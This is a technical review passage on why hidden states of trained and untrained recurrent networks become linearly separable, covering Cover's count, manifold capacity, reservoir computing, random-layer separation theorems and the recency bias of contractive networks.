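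Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s and its hidden state depends almost entirely on the last six symbols. The hidden states for longer strings then form at most 64 clusters. In 108 dimensions, if the cluster centres are in general position and the clusters are tight enough, any labelling that gives all states in a cluster the same label is linearly separable, whether the sample holds 10,000 hidden states or a million. Comparing the dimension with the number of hidden states instead of the number of clusters would therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that dimension doesn't explain the separability.

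In the automaton study, the networks that Muškardin and colleagues constructed from automata have one dense cluster per transition, and every trained network had at least that many hidden units. If training produced the same arrangement, with the cluster centres in general position, a linear readout could separate the clusters under any labels, because there would be no more clusters than dimensions. Training's accomplishment would then be grouping the right strings together, and the existence of a separating hyperplane would add no further evidence. Few of the trained networks seem to have been arranged this way, since k-means often left mixed clusters.

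Work on manifold capacity, which comes from neuroscience, examines how tight a cluster has to be. *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes this capacity as the critical number of linearly separable category manifolds per neuron. A manifold here is the set of all responses of a group of neurons to one object, such as a dog seen from many angles and distances. Chung and colleagues assume that each manifold extends in $D$ directions and that all of its points share one random label. They ask how many manifolds a hyperplane in $N$ dimensions can separate.

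Two extremes bound the answer. Manifolds that shrink to points have Cover's capacity of $2N$. At the other extreme, each manifold grows without limit until it fills a $D$-dimensional flat space. A hyperplane can keep such a flat on one side only if it runs parallel to it, so the readout's weight vector must be perpendicular to all $D$ of its directions. With $P$ manifolds in general position, this uses up $PD$ dimensions. The readout then has to separate $P$ points in the remaining $N - PD$ dimensions, and the number of separable dichotomies is $C(P, N-PD)$. Setting $P$ equal to twice the remaining dimensions gives a critical ratio of

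$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

In 50 dimensions, the capacity is 100 for points, about 33 for unlimited lines, 20 for planes and 9 for five-dimensional flats. Manifolds of finite size have capacities between those of points and unlimited flats. Even when each manifold contains infinitely many points, the number of manifolds that a hyperplane can separate grows in proportion to $N$.

For intermediate sizes, Chung and colleagues approximate each manifold by a ball. They derive the ball's radius and dimension from the manifold's anchor points, which determine the position of the hyperplane with the largest margin. Capacity falls smoothly as the radius grows, changing from high to low around a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$ relative to the manifold's distance from the origin. Clusters that vary in many directions must therefore be tighter to count as points. When manifolds are large,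 rare labels no longer raise capacity, which is close to $1/D$ per dimension even for a very small minority class.

These formulas assume that the manifolds have random orientations, which clusters in a recurrent network probably don't. When strings share their last few symbols, their hidden states differ only in what remains of the earlier ones. The same recurrent matrix $W$ has acted on that remainder in every cluster, so the clusters may stretch in similar directions. In the extreme case, they all extend along the same $D$ directions, and the weight vector only has to be orthogonal to those, which leaves $N - D$ dimensions instead of $N - PD$. With 50 dimensions and $D = 5$, the capacity would be 90 clusters rather than 9. Rotondo, Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) treat data in which the points come in groups of $k$ variants of each input, which is closer to a finite sample of hidden states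 than continuous manifolds are.

Counting hidden states can make a separability result seem more surprising than it is, while counting clusters can make it seem less surprising than it is if the clusters are wide. A researcher would need to measure the number and spread of the clusters to know how much dimension contributes to separability.

### A random network that reaches the limit

Marzi and colleagues tested Cover's count on a random recurrent network, or reservoir, of spiking neurons, which either fire or stay silent in each time slot. Eight input neurons each fired once, at one of 20 possible times, and their signals reached the reservoir after random delays. Each reservoir neuron also sent signals to four others, and fired whenever at least two signals arrived in the same slot. The researchers counted how often each of the $N$ neurons fired and used these counts as the vector for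 the readout.

They generated 100 random input patterns, assigned each to one of two classes at random, and checked whether a linear support vector machine could separate the resulting vectors. Without the reservoir, the eight firing times would have given almost no chance of separating 100 arbitrary labels. With it, the share of separable labellings depended heavily on how many reservoir neurons each input neuron reached:

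| Reservoir neurons reached by each input | Result | Share of neurons firing in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Nearly every labelling separable when $N > P/1.5$, or about 67 neurons | 0.2 at 50% |
| 30% | Most labellings separable when $N > P/1.25$, or 80 neurons | 0.08 |
| 20% | Very few labellings separable | 0.03 |

With dense enough connections, the reservoir did as well as vectors of independent Gaussian random numbers, which are in general position, and matched Cover's upper limit. An untrained recurrent network can therefore reach the maximum linear separability that its number of units allows. But the failure at 20% shows that the vectors may have fewer usable dimensions than the network has units. When few neurons fire, most coordinates of each vector are zero, and the vectors are unlikely to be in general position.

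The experiment measured memorisation, because the researchers scored the readout on the same patterns they had fitted it to. Small changes in input timing often caused large changes in the output. Marzi and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful for storing patterns but a possible drawback for generalisation. They contrast it with the smooth response of echo state networks, the standard reservoirs with continuous units. The patterns were also independent of one another, unlike strings that share a beginning or an ending. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a random tanh network would perform with meaningful labels on new sequences.

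### Frozen random layers

Coil and Cheney tested whether Cover's theorem explains why some feedforward networks do better when part of the network stays random. They trained networks built from three-layer blocks on three sets of small images, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version they trained every layer, and in the other they left the middle layer of each block at its initial random weights. They trained 25 networks of each version for every setting.

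Their linear separability score is the accuracy of a least-squares classifier fitted to a layer's activations on the training images. They report it mainly for test images, so it is a form of held-out accuracy and not separability in Cover's sense. They then varied the width of the frozen layers relative to the trainable ones, expecting the benefit to appear when the frozen layers expanded the data into more dimensions. The networks' average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

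| Width of the middle layer relative to the others | Middle layer frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.453 | 0.463 |
| 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.402 |
| 16 | 0.443 | 0.382 |

Coil and Cheney conclude that the theorem isn't a sufficient explanation, partly because networks benefited even when the frozen layer was narrower than the rest. The CIFAR-10 test scores don't support the claim about narrower layers, since freezing a quarter-width layer lowered accuracy and freezing a half-width layer made no significant difference. On CIFAR-100, freezing a half-width layer did help. Freezing a layer as wide as the rest also helped on CIFAR-10, even though a random layer of that width adds no dimensions.

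Coil and Cheney got better evidence by freezing randomly chosen individual weights throughout the network, which leaves the width of every layer unchanged. This too tended to speed up learning. After two passes through CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 0.386 with no weights frozen and 0.398 with half of them frozen. They suspect that freezing regularises the network, limiting how closely it can fit its training data, or makes the training objective smoother, but they leave both ideas for future work.

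Cover's theorem can't explain the difference between the frozen and trainable versions. Both had the same layer widths and saw the same images, so $P$ and $N$ were equal, and Cover's count is the same for both when the points are in general position. The same holds for a trained recurrent network and its untrained copy, unless the hidden states of one depart further from general position.

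## How does a random recurrent network separate different input sequences?

Cover's count takes the hidden states as given, so it doesn't explain how a network with random weights arranges them usefully. Engineers have relied on that arrangement for more than two decades in reservoir computing. *Unfolding recurrence by Green's functions for optimized reservoir computing* (Nestler, Keup and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks of 2001 and the liquid state machines that Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram introduced in 2002. Echo state networks use continuous units like those of an Elman network, while liquid state machines use spiking neurons.

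### Random weights and a ridge readout

In both designs the recurrent weights keep their random values, and the designer trains only the readout. *Separation Capacity of Linear Reservoirs with Random Connectivity Matrix* (Boutaib, 2024) explains why this is practical. Training the recurrent matrix on long sequences easily becomes numerically unstable, because an input passes through the matrix once for every later step. Fitting a linear readout to fixed hidden states, by contrast, is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

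The usual method is ridge regression. Let the columns of an $N \times P$ matrix $H$ be the hidden states, and let the columns of $Y$ be the targets. For classification, a target has a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression finds the readout matrix $V$ that minimises the squared error $\|VH - Y\|^2$ plus a penalty $\gamma\|V\|^2$ on large weights, and the solution is

$$V = Y H^\top (H H^\top + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

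A row of ones in $H$ supplies the offset. Because of the ridge penalty $\gamma$, the distance between hidden states affects how well the readout can separate them. If the states vary along a direction with singular value $s$, ridge regression multiplies that direction's contribution to the fit by $s^2/(s^2+\gamma)$, which is close to zero when $s^2$ is much smaller than $\gamma$. A ridge readout can therefore fail to distinguish two classes that are linearly separable but differ only slightly.

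### The echo state property and the gain

A reservoir is useful only if its hidden state reflects the input and not the state it happened to start in. Jaeger called this the echo state property: two copies of the network that start in different states and read the same input must end up in the same state as the input goes on. For an Elman network, a sufficient condition follows in one line. Since tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, the hidden states $h_t$ and $h'_t$ of the two copies satisfy

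$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \sigma_{\max}(W)\,\|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which it can stretch a vector. If this is below 1, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. In the one-unit network from the parity example, with $W = 0.5$, two copies that start at −1 and 1 are within 0.002 of each other after ten symbols.

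In practice, designers more often look at the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of $W$. Boutaib describes the usual choice as a large reservoir with either the spectral radius or the largest singular value just below 1. If the entries of $W$ are independent with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where $g$ is the gain, then in a large network the spectral radius is about $g$ and the largest singular value is about $2g$. A gain of 0.9 therefore gives a spectral radius of about 0.9 but a largest singular value of about 1.8, so the one-line proof no longer applies.

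The spectral radius is a rule of thumb for whether a nonlinear network has the echo state property. With no bias and no input, a spectral radius above 1 makes the zero state unstable, so the property fails. But strong input can push tanh units into the flat parts of their curve, where they respond weakly to changes, and the property can then hold even with a spectral radius above 1. It also fails for some weight matrices with a spectral radius below 1.

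The inequality above also applies to two different strings once they reach a shared ending. The gap produced by their earlier symbols then shrinks, which biases the reservoir towards recent input. Too low a gain makes different strings hard to distinguish, while too high a gain can make the dynamics chaotic, so that tiny differences in the input grow. Nestler and colleagues cite earlier work that found good computational properties near the boundary between the two regimes.

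### Distinct states and separable classes

Maass, Natschläger and Markram use the term "separation property" for a reservoir's ability to send different inputs to different internal states. This property concerns pairs of inputs and involves no labels, whereas linear separability concerns whole classes.

The one-unit parity network has the separation property on its sample because its five hidden states are all distinct, but those states are not linearly separable by parity. Conversely, two classes can be linearly separable even when all strings within each class share a hidden state. The parity network that van Rossem and Saxe trained moved toward this case as it merged the hidden states of strings with the same future outputs. Training can therefore weaken the separation property while improving the network at its task. Boutaib similarly notes that forcing full separation may not help when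 the task is specific.

If two strings with different labels lead to the same hidden state, no readout can classify both correctly. To make the classes linearly separable, the network must also spread the states out in a way that suits the labels. A single random layer can do a surprising amount of this.

### One random layer can be enough

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* that two random layers of ReLU units, with Gaussian weights and uniformly distributed biases, make two classes of points linearly separable with high probability if the layers are wide enough. The result holds for classes in a ball of radius 1, however tangled they are, as long as every point of one class is at least a distance $\delta$ from every point of the other.

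For finite sets, the first layer's width has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points. The second layer's width has to grow as a power of the number of points in one class, and the exponent rises steeply as $\delta$ shrinks. The theorem holds for any labelling of a finite sample, even a meaningless one. Dirksen and colleagues expect that their exponent can be lowered, because networks in other work can memorise the labels with roughly as many neurons as points.

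They also proved a version for infinite classes. It replaces the number of points with the number of small balls needed to cover each class, and adds a measure of how far each class extends in a random direction. In the worst case, the second layer's width is exponential in the input dimension $d$, but it can be much smaller if the classes have a simple structure, for example if they lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces.

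In this version, if every possible input belongs to one of the two sets, the hyperplane that the theorem guarantees also classifies held-out inputs correctly. Fitting a readout to a sample may produce a different hyperplane, and the guaranteed margin determines how well that readout will generalise. The finite version does not imply that points outside the sample will be classified correctly.

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, reduced the two layers to one. For $P$ points in a ball of radius 1, with random weight vectors of length 1 and biases uniform between −1 and 1, they showed that separation succeeds with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the width $N$ satisfies

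$$N \ge \frac{\ln(P/\eta)}{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{8(d-1)}\left(\frac{\delta^2}{8}\right)^d.$$

In the proof, each ReLU unit corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space. The unit's output is zero on one side of the hyperplane and equals the distance from it on the other. The proof takes the points in order of their distance from the origin. Each point has a hyperplane that separates it from all points of the opposite class that are no farther out, because the ball centered at the origin with that point on its surface has a thin enough slice at the point that contains none of them.

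Given one such unit per point, we can choose the readout weights one at a time, starting with the innermost point. Each point's own unit gets a weight with the sign of the point's class. Only the units of points farther in can push the point towards the wrong class, and their weights are already fixed, so a large enough new weight outweighs them. A random unit provides the hyperplane for a given point with probability at least $p$. With $N$ units, the chance that any of the $P$ hyperplanes is missing is at most $P(1-p)^N$, which is below $\eta$ at the stated width. The readout can give any surplus units zero weight.

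In three dimensions, with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula requires about 4.8 million units for 100 points and about 13 million for a billion. By Cover's count, a billion points with arbitrary labels would almost never be linearly separable at that width, but the requirement can grow slowly here because nearby points must share a label. For small samples, the bound is far larger than necessary. With the symbols coded as −1 and 1 and the result scaled to radius 1, it requires about $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ units for the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, although 1,023 units and an offset are enough for any labels if the hidden states are in general position.

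The guaranteed margin is also tiny. In the three-dimensional example with 100 points, it is below $10^{-229}$, because each readout weight may have to outweigh all the previous ones. Actual margins may be much larger, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a ridge readout would succeed.

Ghosal and colleagues extended the result to infinite classes by covering them with balls, so it too can apply to inputs outside a sample. A second bound removes the direct dependence on the input dimension $d$ by replacing $d$ with a number that depends on how widely the data extend in random directions, but this number still appears in an exponent.

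Much narrower layers are enough for simpler data. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, considered two classes that each fill an $r$-dimensional subspace, where the subspaces meet only at the origin. They proved that one random layer whose units square their input makes the two classes linearly separable. The required width grows roughly as $r^3$, whatever the ambient dimension. The guarantee covers every point in both subspaces except the origin, including points outside the sample.

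Squaring works here because the readout can combine the units into a quadratic function of the input, and some quadratic functions are positive on one subspace and negative on the other. Each unit gives one random quadratic function on each subspace. An $r$-dimensional subspace has $r(r+1)/2$ independent quadratic functions, so $r(r+1)$ random units are almost always enough to produce any pair of quadratic functions, one on each subspace. For $r = 4$, 20 units are enough, although the margin may be small.

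Xu and colleagues then checked what training adds. They generated data from two four-dimensional subspaces in 16 dimensions and trained two kinds of feedforward network, one with ReLU units and one with squaring units. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units. They fitted linear readouts to both hidden layers before training and after each of 100 epochs. The readouts had perfect accuracy at every point in all five trials, including before training.

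This result depended on the geometry of the classes, not just on high dimension. The synthetic data had 5,000 training points per class, while a linear readout with an offset on 128 units has a capacity of only 258 randomly labelled points. The same researchers report near-perfect accuracy on 10,000 training images from Fashion MNIST and from CIFAR-10, using random layers of about 2,048 to 4,096 units. Dimension may explain much more of the accuracy on these images, because any two of the ten classes contain 2,000 images in total, and a readout on 2,048 units can separate that many under any labelling if their vectors are in general position. The researchers give only training accuracy for these images, whereas sufficiently wide random layers also reached perfect test accuracy on the synthetic subspaces.

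### Recurrence carries earlier inputs forward

The theorems on random layers assume that the whole input arrives at once as a vector. A recurrent network receives one symbol per step, so earlier symbols can affect the readout only through what remains of them in the hidden state. Boutaib isolates this part of the mechanism by studying linear reservoirs, which have no tanh or ReLU. For a sequence of numbers $x_0, \dots, x_T$, with every input weight equal to 1, the final hidden state is

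$$f(x) = \sum_{s=0}^{T} W^s u\, x_{T-s},$$

where $u$ is a vector of ones. An input from $s$ steps ago is multiplied by the vector $W^s u$, so each position in the sequence has its own direction in the hidden space.

Even in a random recurrent network with one hidden unit, two different input sequences of the same length produce the same state only if the recurrent weight is a root of a certain polynomial, which a weight drawn from a continuous distribution almost never is. Separation in this bare sense is therefore easy to achieve, and the distance between the states matters more.

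Boutaib bounds that distance on average over random draws of $W$. Let $B$ be the $(T+1) \times (T+1)$ matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$, counting from zero, is the expected dot product of $W^j u$ and $W^k u$. These entries are sums of moments of the random weights, meaning expected values of products of them, and for one hidden unit they reduce to the expected value of $W^{j+k}$. For any two sequences $x$ and $y$,

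$$\lambda_{\min}(B)\,\|x-y\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le \lambda_{\max}(B)\,\|x-y\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. As sequences get longer, the smallest eigenvalue can only fall or stay the same, so the guarantee for the worst-separated pair weakens. For one unit with a standard normal weight, Boutaib's asymptotic formula puts it at about 0.003 for $T = 25$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for $T = 100$.

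Boutaib measures how evenly a reservoir separates different kinds of sequences by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A value near 1 means the reservoir separates sequences mainly along one direction and compresses other differences. He proves that for matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the usual choice of standard deviation, proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, is asymptotically the best by this measure.

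A short calculation shows how the gain enters. When $N$ is much larger than the sequence length, the vectors $W^s u$ are nearly perpendicular and have expected squared lengths of about $N g^{2s}$. These are then approximately the eigenvalues of $B$. For a sequence of 21 inputs, this gives:

| Gain | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest | Largest eigenvalue as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 trillion | 0.75 |
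| 0.9 | 68 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 45 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | about 11 million | 0.56 |

At a gain of 1, a difference between two input sequences produces the same expected distance between their hidden states, whatever its position in the sequence. Even a slightly different gain makes that distance depend on position, and the effect compounds with sequence length.

Symmetric random matrices do worse on long sequences, even at the best scaling, because the directions for different positions overlap. Boutaib's estimates imply that in a large symmetric reservoir the vectors $u$ and $W^2u$ are at an angle of about 45 degrees, so a change in the current input can partly cancel a change from two steps earlier.

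These results apply to every pair of sequences of a given length, including pairs outside a sample, but only on average over reservoirs. They do not involve classes, and Boutaib states that they provide no bound on generalisation error. However, his numerical experiments on classification, memory and forecasting suggest that reservoirs with more even separation are more useful to a readout.

*On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves a result of this kind for nonlinear networks, as a step towards showing that gradient descent can train a very wide Elman network with ReLU units to fit its training data. The recurrent and input weights have variance $2/N$, and there are finitely many input sequences, whose first inputs all differ by at least $\delta$. With high probability, the hidden states of any two sequences then stay distinct at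 every step, and removing from one state its component along the other leaves a vector of length at least $\delta/2$. The paper proves this bound for the part of each state that is perpendicular to all the hidden states of earlier steps.

Drawing the weights with variance $2/N$ keeps the signal from dying out, because multiplying a vector by the weight matrix roughly doubles its squared length and the ReLU then roughly halves it. The hard part of the proof is that a recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so its hidden state already depends on the weights that will multiply it next.

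Allen-Zhu and colleagues split each hidden state into a component in the span of all earlier states and a remainder perpendicular to them. Although the network reuses the same random matrix at every step, the matrix acts on the remainder as if it were newly drawn. They show that the remainder shrinks no faster than about $1/L^2$ for sequences of length $L$, apart from logarithmic factors, so each step includes enough fresh randomness to preserve nearly all of the separation.

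This result covers only pairs in a finite sample, and it guarantees neither linear separability of classes nor held-out accuracy. Its conditions also fit formal languages poorly. It assumes that every sequence in the sample starts with a different input, so a sample of strings over two symbols could contain at most two strings. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that a weaker assumption would be possible but don't work it out. The proof also requires many more hidden units than there are hidden states in the sample, whereas the networks of Muškardin and colleagues had far fewer.

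### Nonlinearity multiplies inputs from different times

A linear reservoir can store a sequence but can't make its classes any easier to separate. A readout $v$ on the final state computes

$$v \cdot f(x) = \sum_{s=0}^{T} (v \cdot W^s u)\, x_{T-s},$$

which is a linear function of the original sequence. If no hyperplane separates the classes in the input, none will do so in the hidden states, however many units the reservoir has.

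Nestler and colleagues analysed a continuous-time network whose units are slightly nonlinear, with activation function $\phi(y) = y + \alpha y^2$ and a small $\alpha$. They expanded the network's response in powers of $\alpha$. The leading term is the response of the linear reservoir. The first correction comes from feeding the squares of that response back through the same recurrent weights. Since the linear response is a weighted sum of past inputs, its square contains products of inputs from pairs of times.

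Such products can make a previously inseparable label separable. Code the symbols 0 and 1 as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the product $x_1 x_2$ is $+1$ when a two-symbol string contains an even number of 1s and $-1$ otherwise. This is the diagonal labelling of a square's corners, which Mehlig made separable by squaring a difference of coordinates. A unit whose linear response is $a x_1 + b x_2$, with $a$ and $b$ not zero, can do the same for inputs from different times, because the square of its response is

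$$(a x_1 + b x_2)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\,x_1 x_2,$$

and a threshold at $a^2 + b^2$ separates even from odd. The random weights need no information about parity, only to give both inputs some influence on the same unit. Parity over longer strings depends on products of more than two inputs, which this first correction doesn't provide.

Tanh is an odd function, so its expansion around zero has no squared term, and its first nonlinear term is cubic. A bias or an input with a nonzero average shifts the units away from zero, which introduces a squared term. Networks that read symbols as vectors of 0s and 1s normally have such a shift, so the same mechanism can work in them.

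To test how much the nonlinearity helps, Nestler and colleagues generated two classes of random time series with different averages and different patterns of fluctuation. Their reservoir had 100 units, a gain of 0.9 and $\alpha$ set to 0.05. They measured separation with a soft margin, which increases with the distance between the class averages along the readout direction and decreases with the spread along it. When the two classes had similar averages, the nonlinear reservoir achieved a much larger soft margin than the linear one, because it could use the difference in fluctuations.

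That improvement appeared only when the input weights were also optimised. With random input weights, the nonlinear reservoir was on average only slightly better than the linear one and sometimes worse. This weakens the result as an explanation of how untrained networks separate classes, since their input weights are random too. Stronger nonlinearities, such as saturating tanh units, might do more, but the expansion applies only to weak ones. The analysis also describes distributions only by their means and covariances, so a larger soft margin means that the classes overlap less but doesn't guarantee that a hyperplane separates them without error.

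Nestler and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of single heartbeats, with 354 examples for training and 4,332 for testing. Across 20 random reservoirs, random input weights gave an average accuracy of 91.7% and optimised ones 97.3%, with or without the nonlinearity. The two classes were already close to linearly separable in the raw recordings, so products of inputs added little. Training only the readout gave most of the accuracy, and also optimising the input weights, with the recurrent weights still random, added 5.6 percentage points.

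## Which labels can an untrained network separate, and which can it not?

The same untrained network can be perfect on one label and useless on another. A network with a single linear unit is enough to show why. It reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates its state by

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad 0 < a < \tfrac12,$$

so that after $T$ symbols

$$h_T = x_T + a\,x_{T-1} + a^2 x_{T-2} + \dots + a^{T-1} x_1.$$

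### The last symbol and parity

Suppose the label is the last symbol. If that symbol is a 1, $h_T$ is at least 1. If it is a 0, the remaining terms add up to less than $a + a^2 + a^3 + \dots = a/(1-a)$, which is below 1 because $a$ is below one half. A threshold at 1 therefore recovers the last symbol of a string of any length. With $a = 0.4$, the state stays below 0.67 after a 0, which leaves a gap of at least 0.33 between the two classes.

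Changing any one symbol in a string flips its parity, but changing the first of $T$ symbols moves the state by only $a^{T-1}$. With $a = 0.4$, this shift is 0.16 for strings of length 3, 0.00026 for length 10 and about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for length 20. The table lists all strings of length 3 in order of their states.

| String | Hidden state ($a = 0.4$) | Last symbol | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
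| 000 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0 | odd |
| 010 | 0.40 | 0 | odd |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0 | even |
| 001 | 1.00 | 1 | odd |
| 101 | 1.16 | 1 | even |
| 011 | 1.40 | 1 | even |
| 111 | 1.56 | 1 | odd |

The last symbol changes once down the table, and parity changes five times. Among the 1,024 states for strings of length 10, the last symbol still changes once, while parity changes 682 times. Other labels fall in between. For example, the second-to-last symbol changes three times at any length of two or more.

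Adding linear units helps with some of these labels, because a hyperplane can separate strings by the symbol at any one position if each position has its own independent direction. Linear units cannot make parity separable at any width, even for strings of length 2, because no hyperplane separates it in the input.

With tanh units, short strings are no obstacle. There are eight strings of length 3, and if their states are in general position in seven or more dimensions, a hyperplane with an offset can separate them under all 256 labellings, parity included. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, argue that random weights almost surely provide such states. If the vectors that encode the symbols are linearly independent, the states of different strings are independent functions of the weights, so random weights will make the states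 linearly independent when there are enough units. (The chapter gives the required dimension as $L^A$ for strings of length $L$ over $A$ symbols, but there are $A^L$ such strings.)

At length 10, the same guarantee would take 1,023 units. With 50 units, Cover's count puts the share of separable labellings below $10^{-220}$. Parity isn't a random labelling, so this doesn't prove that every 50-unit network fails on it. Van Rossem and Saxe's trained network computed parity correctly with only 100 units, but there is no particular reason to expect an untrained network's states to be arranged by parity.

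### Why success on short strings may not carry over

A readout that separates all strings of length 3 by parity may only be fitting eight separate vectors. Each additional symbol doubles the number of strings, which roughly doubles the number of units needed to guarantee that any label is separable. The states for longer strings also lie closer together, because the early symbols have less and less effect on them.

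*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proves that an untrained contractive reservoir of any width must eventually fail on some languages, such as the strings that start with an a and continue only with b's. A reservoir is contractive if reading the same symbol always brings two states closer together by at least a constant factor $C < 1$. Contraction is the usual way to secure the echo state property.

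A string of $T$ b's is not in the language, but an a followed by $T-1$ b's is. After the first symbol, the network reads the same $T-1$ b's in both cases. In a contractive network, a long run of b's drives every state towards one fixed point, so the two final states become arbitrarily close as $T$ grows. A continuous readout then gives nearly equal outputs for the two strings, so for large enough $T$ it cannot give 0 for one and 1 for the other, as it should.

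The proof requires a continuous readout. If the one-unit network encodes the symbol a as 1 and b as 0, the two states are $a^{T-1}$ and 0. The discontinuous rule "above zero" then separates them at every length, although the margin shrinks towards zero as the length grows.

Even a hard threshold of this kind cannot separate strings by parity. Putting a 0 or a 1 in front of a long string gives two strings with opposite parity and nearly the same state. As the strings get longer, the states of such pairs approach limit points, so a hyperplane that separates every pair must pass through all the limit points. With one unit, this is impossible because a single threshold cannot equal infinitely many limit points. With more units, it is impossible whenever the limit points span the whole space, as they should in a random tanh network.

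Rounding makes the problem appear much sooner. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, the one-unit network with $a = 0.4$ cannot distinguish two strings of about 20 symbols that end in a 1 and differ only at the start.

Paaßen and colleagues note that their theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, and that one can in principle construct a contractive reservoir that recognises any given finite language. They leave open whether reservoirs with $C \ge 1$ can do more. To overcome the limit, they add an external memory and train a classifier to decide when to store a state and when to recall it. With a suitable reservoir, the resulting network can recognise every regular language, but part of its recurrent loop then depends on training.

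Trained networks can also fail on long strings. Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada observe in *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks* that trained networks usually behave like finite-state machines only up to a certain string length. A comparison on short strings can therefore overrate both the trained and the untrained network, so it is worth scoring both on strings longer than any used to fit the readout.

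### Grouping by recent symbols

The one-unit network sorts strings by their endings. With $a = 0.4$, strings ending in 0 have states between 0 and 0.67, and strings ending in 1 have states between 1 and 1.67. Each interval contains two smaller ones for the second-to-last symbol, and so on. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that every contractive network has this tendency. If two strings share their last $r$ symbols, applying the contraction once per shared symbol gives

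$$\|h - h'\| \le C^{r} D,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the final states and $D$ is the diameter of the state space.

Their own networks had 16 logistic units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, so $D$ is 4. They drew the initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A recurrent matrix drawn this way has a largest singular value of about 2.3, and the slope of the logistic function is at most one quarter, so $C$ is about 0.58. Any two strings that share their last ten symbols therefore lead to states less than 0.02 apart. A tanh unit has a slope of up to 1, so it needs smaller recurrent weights for the same guarantee.

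Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols, can approximate any contractive network as closely as desired. They also prove the converse, that a contractive network can simulate any such machine. The length of the memory depends on the readout as well as on the network. For a linear readout with weight vector $v$, ignoring all but the last $L$ symbols changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$ if

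$$L \ge \frac{\ln\big(\|v\|\,D/\varepsilon\big)}{\ln(1/C)}.$$

The memory grows very slowly with the size of the readout weights. With $C = 0.4$, making the weights a thousand times larger adds between seven and eight symbols, and a ridge penalty discourages weights of that size.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful this organisation is for predicting the next symbol. They ran each untrained network on a training sequence, grouped its hidden states by k-means into at most 300 clusters, and counted which symbol followed each cluster. This readout is a table of frequencies rather than a hyperplane. They compared its predictions with those of trained networks and of variable-length Markov models, which use the last few symbols and look further back only where this improves prediction.

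One sequence came from the fluctuations of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other was made of strings with nested dependencies: each 1 or 2 in the first half determines a 3 or 4 in the second half, in reverse order. The scores are the average surprise per symbol on test data. Lower is better, and uniform guessing gives a score of 1.

| Sequence | Clusters from untrained networks | Trained networks | Variable-length Markov model |
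|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Nested strings | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained networks achieved about 97% of the trained networks' improvement over guessing. On the nested strings, they achieved about two thirds, and the Markov model did somewhat better than they did. Tiňo and colleagues calculate that the best possible score on the nested strings is 0.477, so training closed most of the gap between what recent symbols can predict and the optimum. They used the training settings that gave the best trained networks, which if anything favours training.

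Both sequences show why chance is the wrong baseline here. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with predictors built from untrained networks and with variable-length Markov models. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén add that a fixed-length Markov model, which some studies of language have used, is often too easy a test.

### Kolen's criticism

The bias towards recent symbols explains why the states of untrained networks form clusters, an observation that had raised doubts about extracting automata from networks. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, found a surprising amount of clustering in randomly generated networks and concluded that cluster analysis of recurrent networks is not justified. Tiňo and colleagues accept that clusters can form without training, but dispute that clusters in an untrained network are meaningless. Strings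 in the same cluster share an ending, which often helps to predict what follows.

Kolen's earlier paper, *Fool's Gold* (1993), gives two more reasons not to read automata into network dynamics. In an automaton, two situations count as the same state only if every possible future input leads to the same outputs from both. Kolen ran a three-unit tanh network, without input, from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one update, all of them gave the same output. At the seventh update, some gave one output and some the other, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region the network can occupy. A cluster containing those starting points would look like one automaton state but not behave like one. However, this network is chaotic, and nearby states in a contractive network only get closer.

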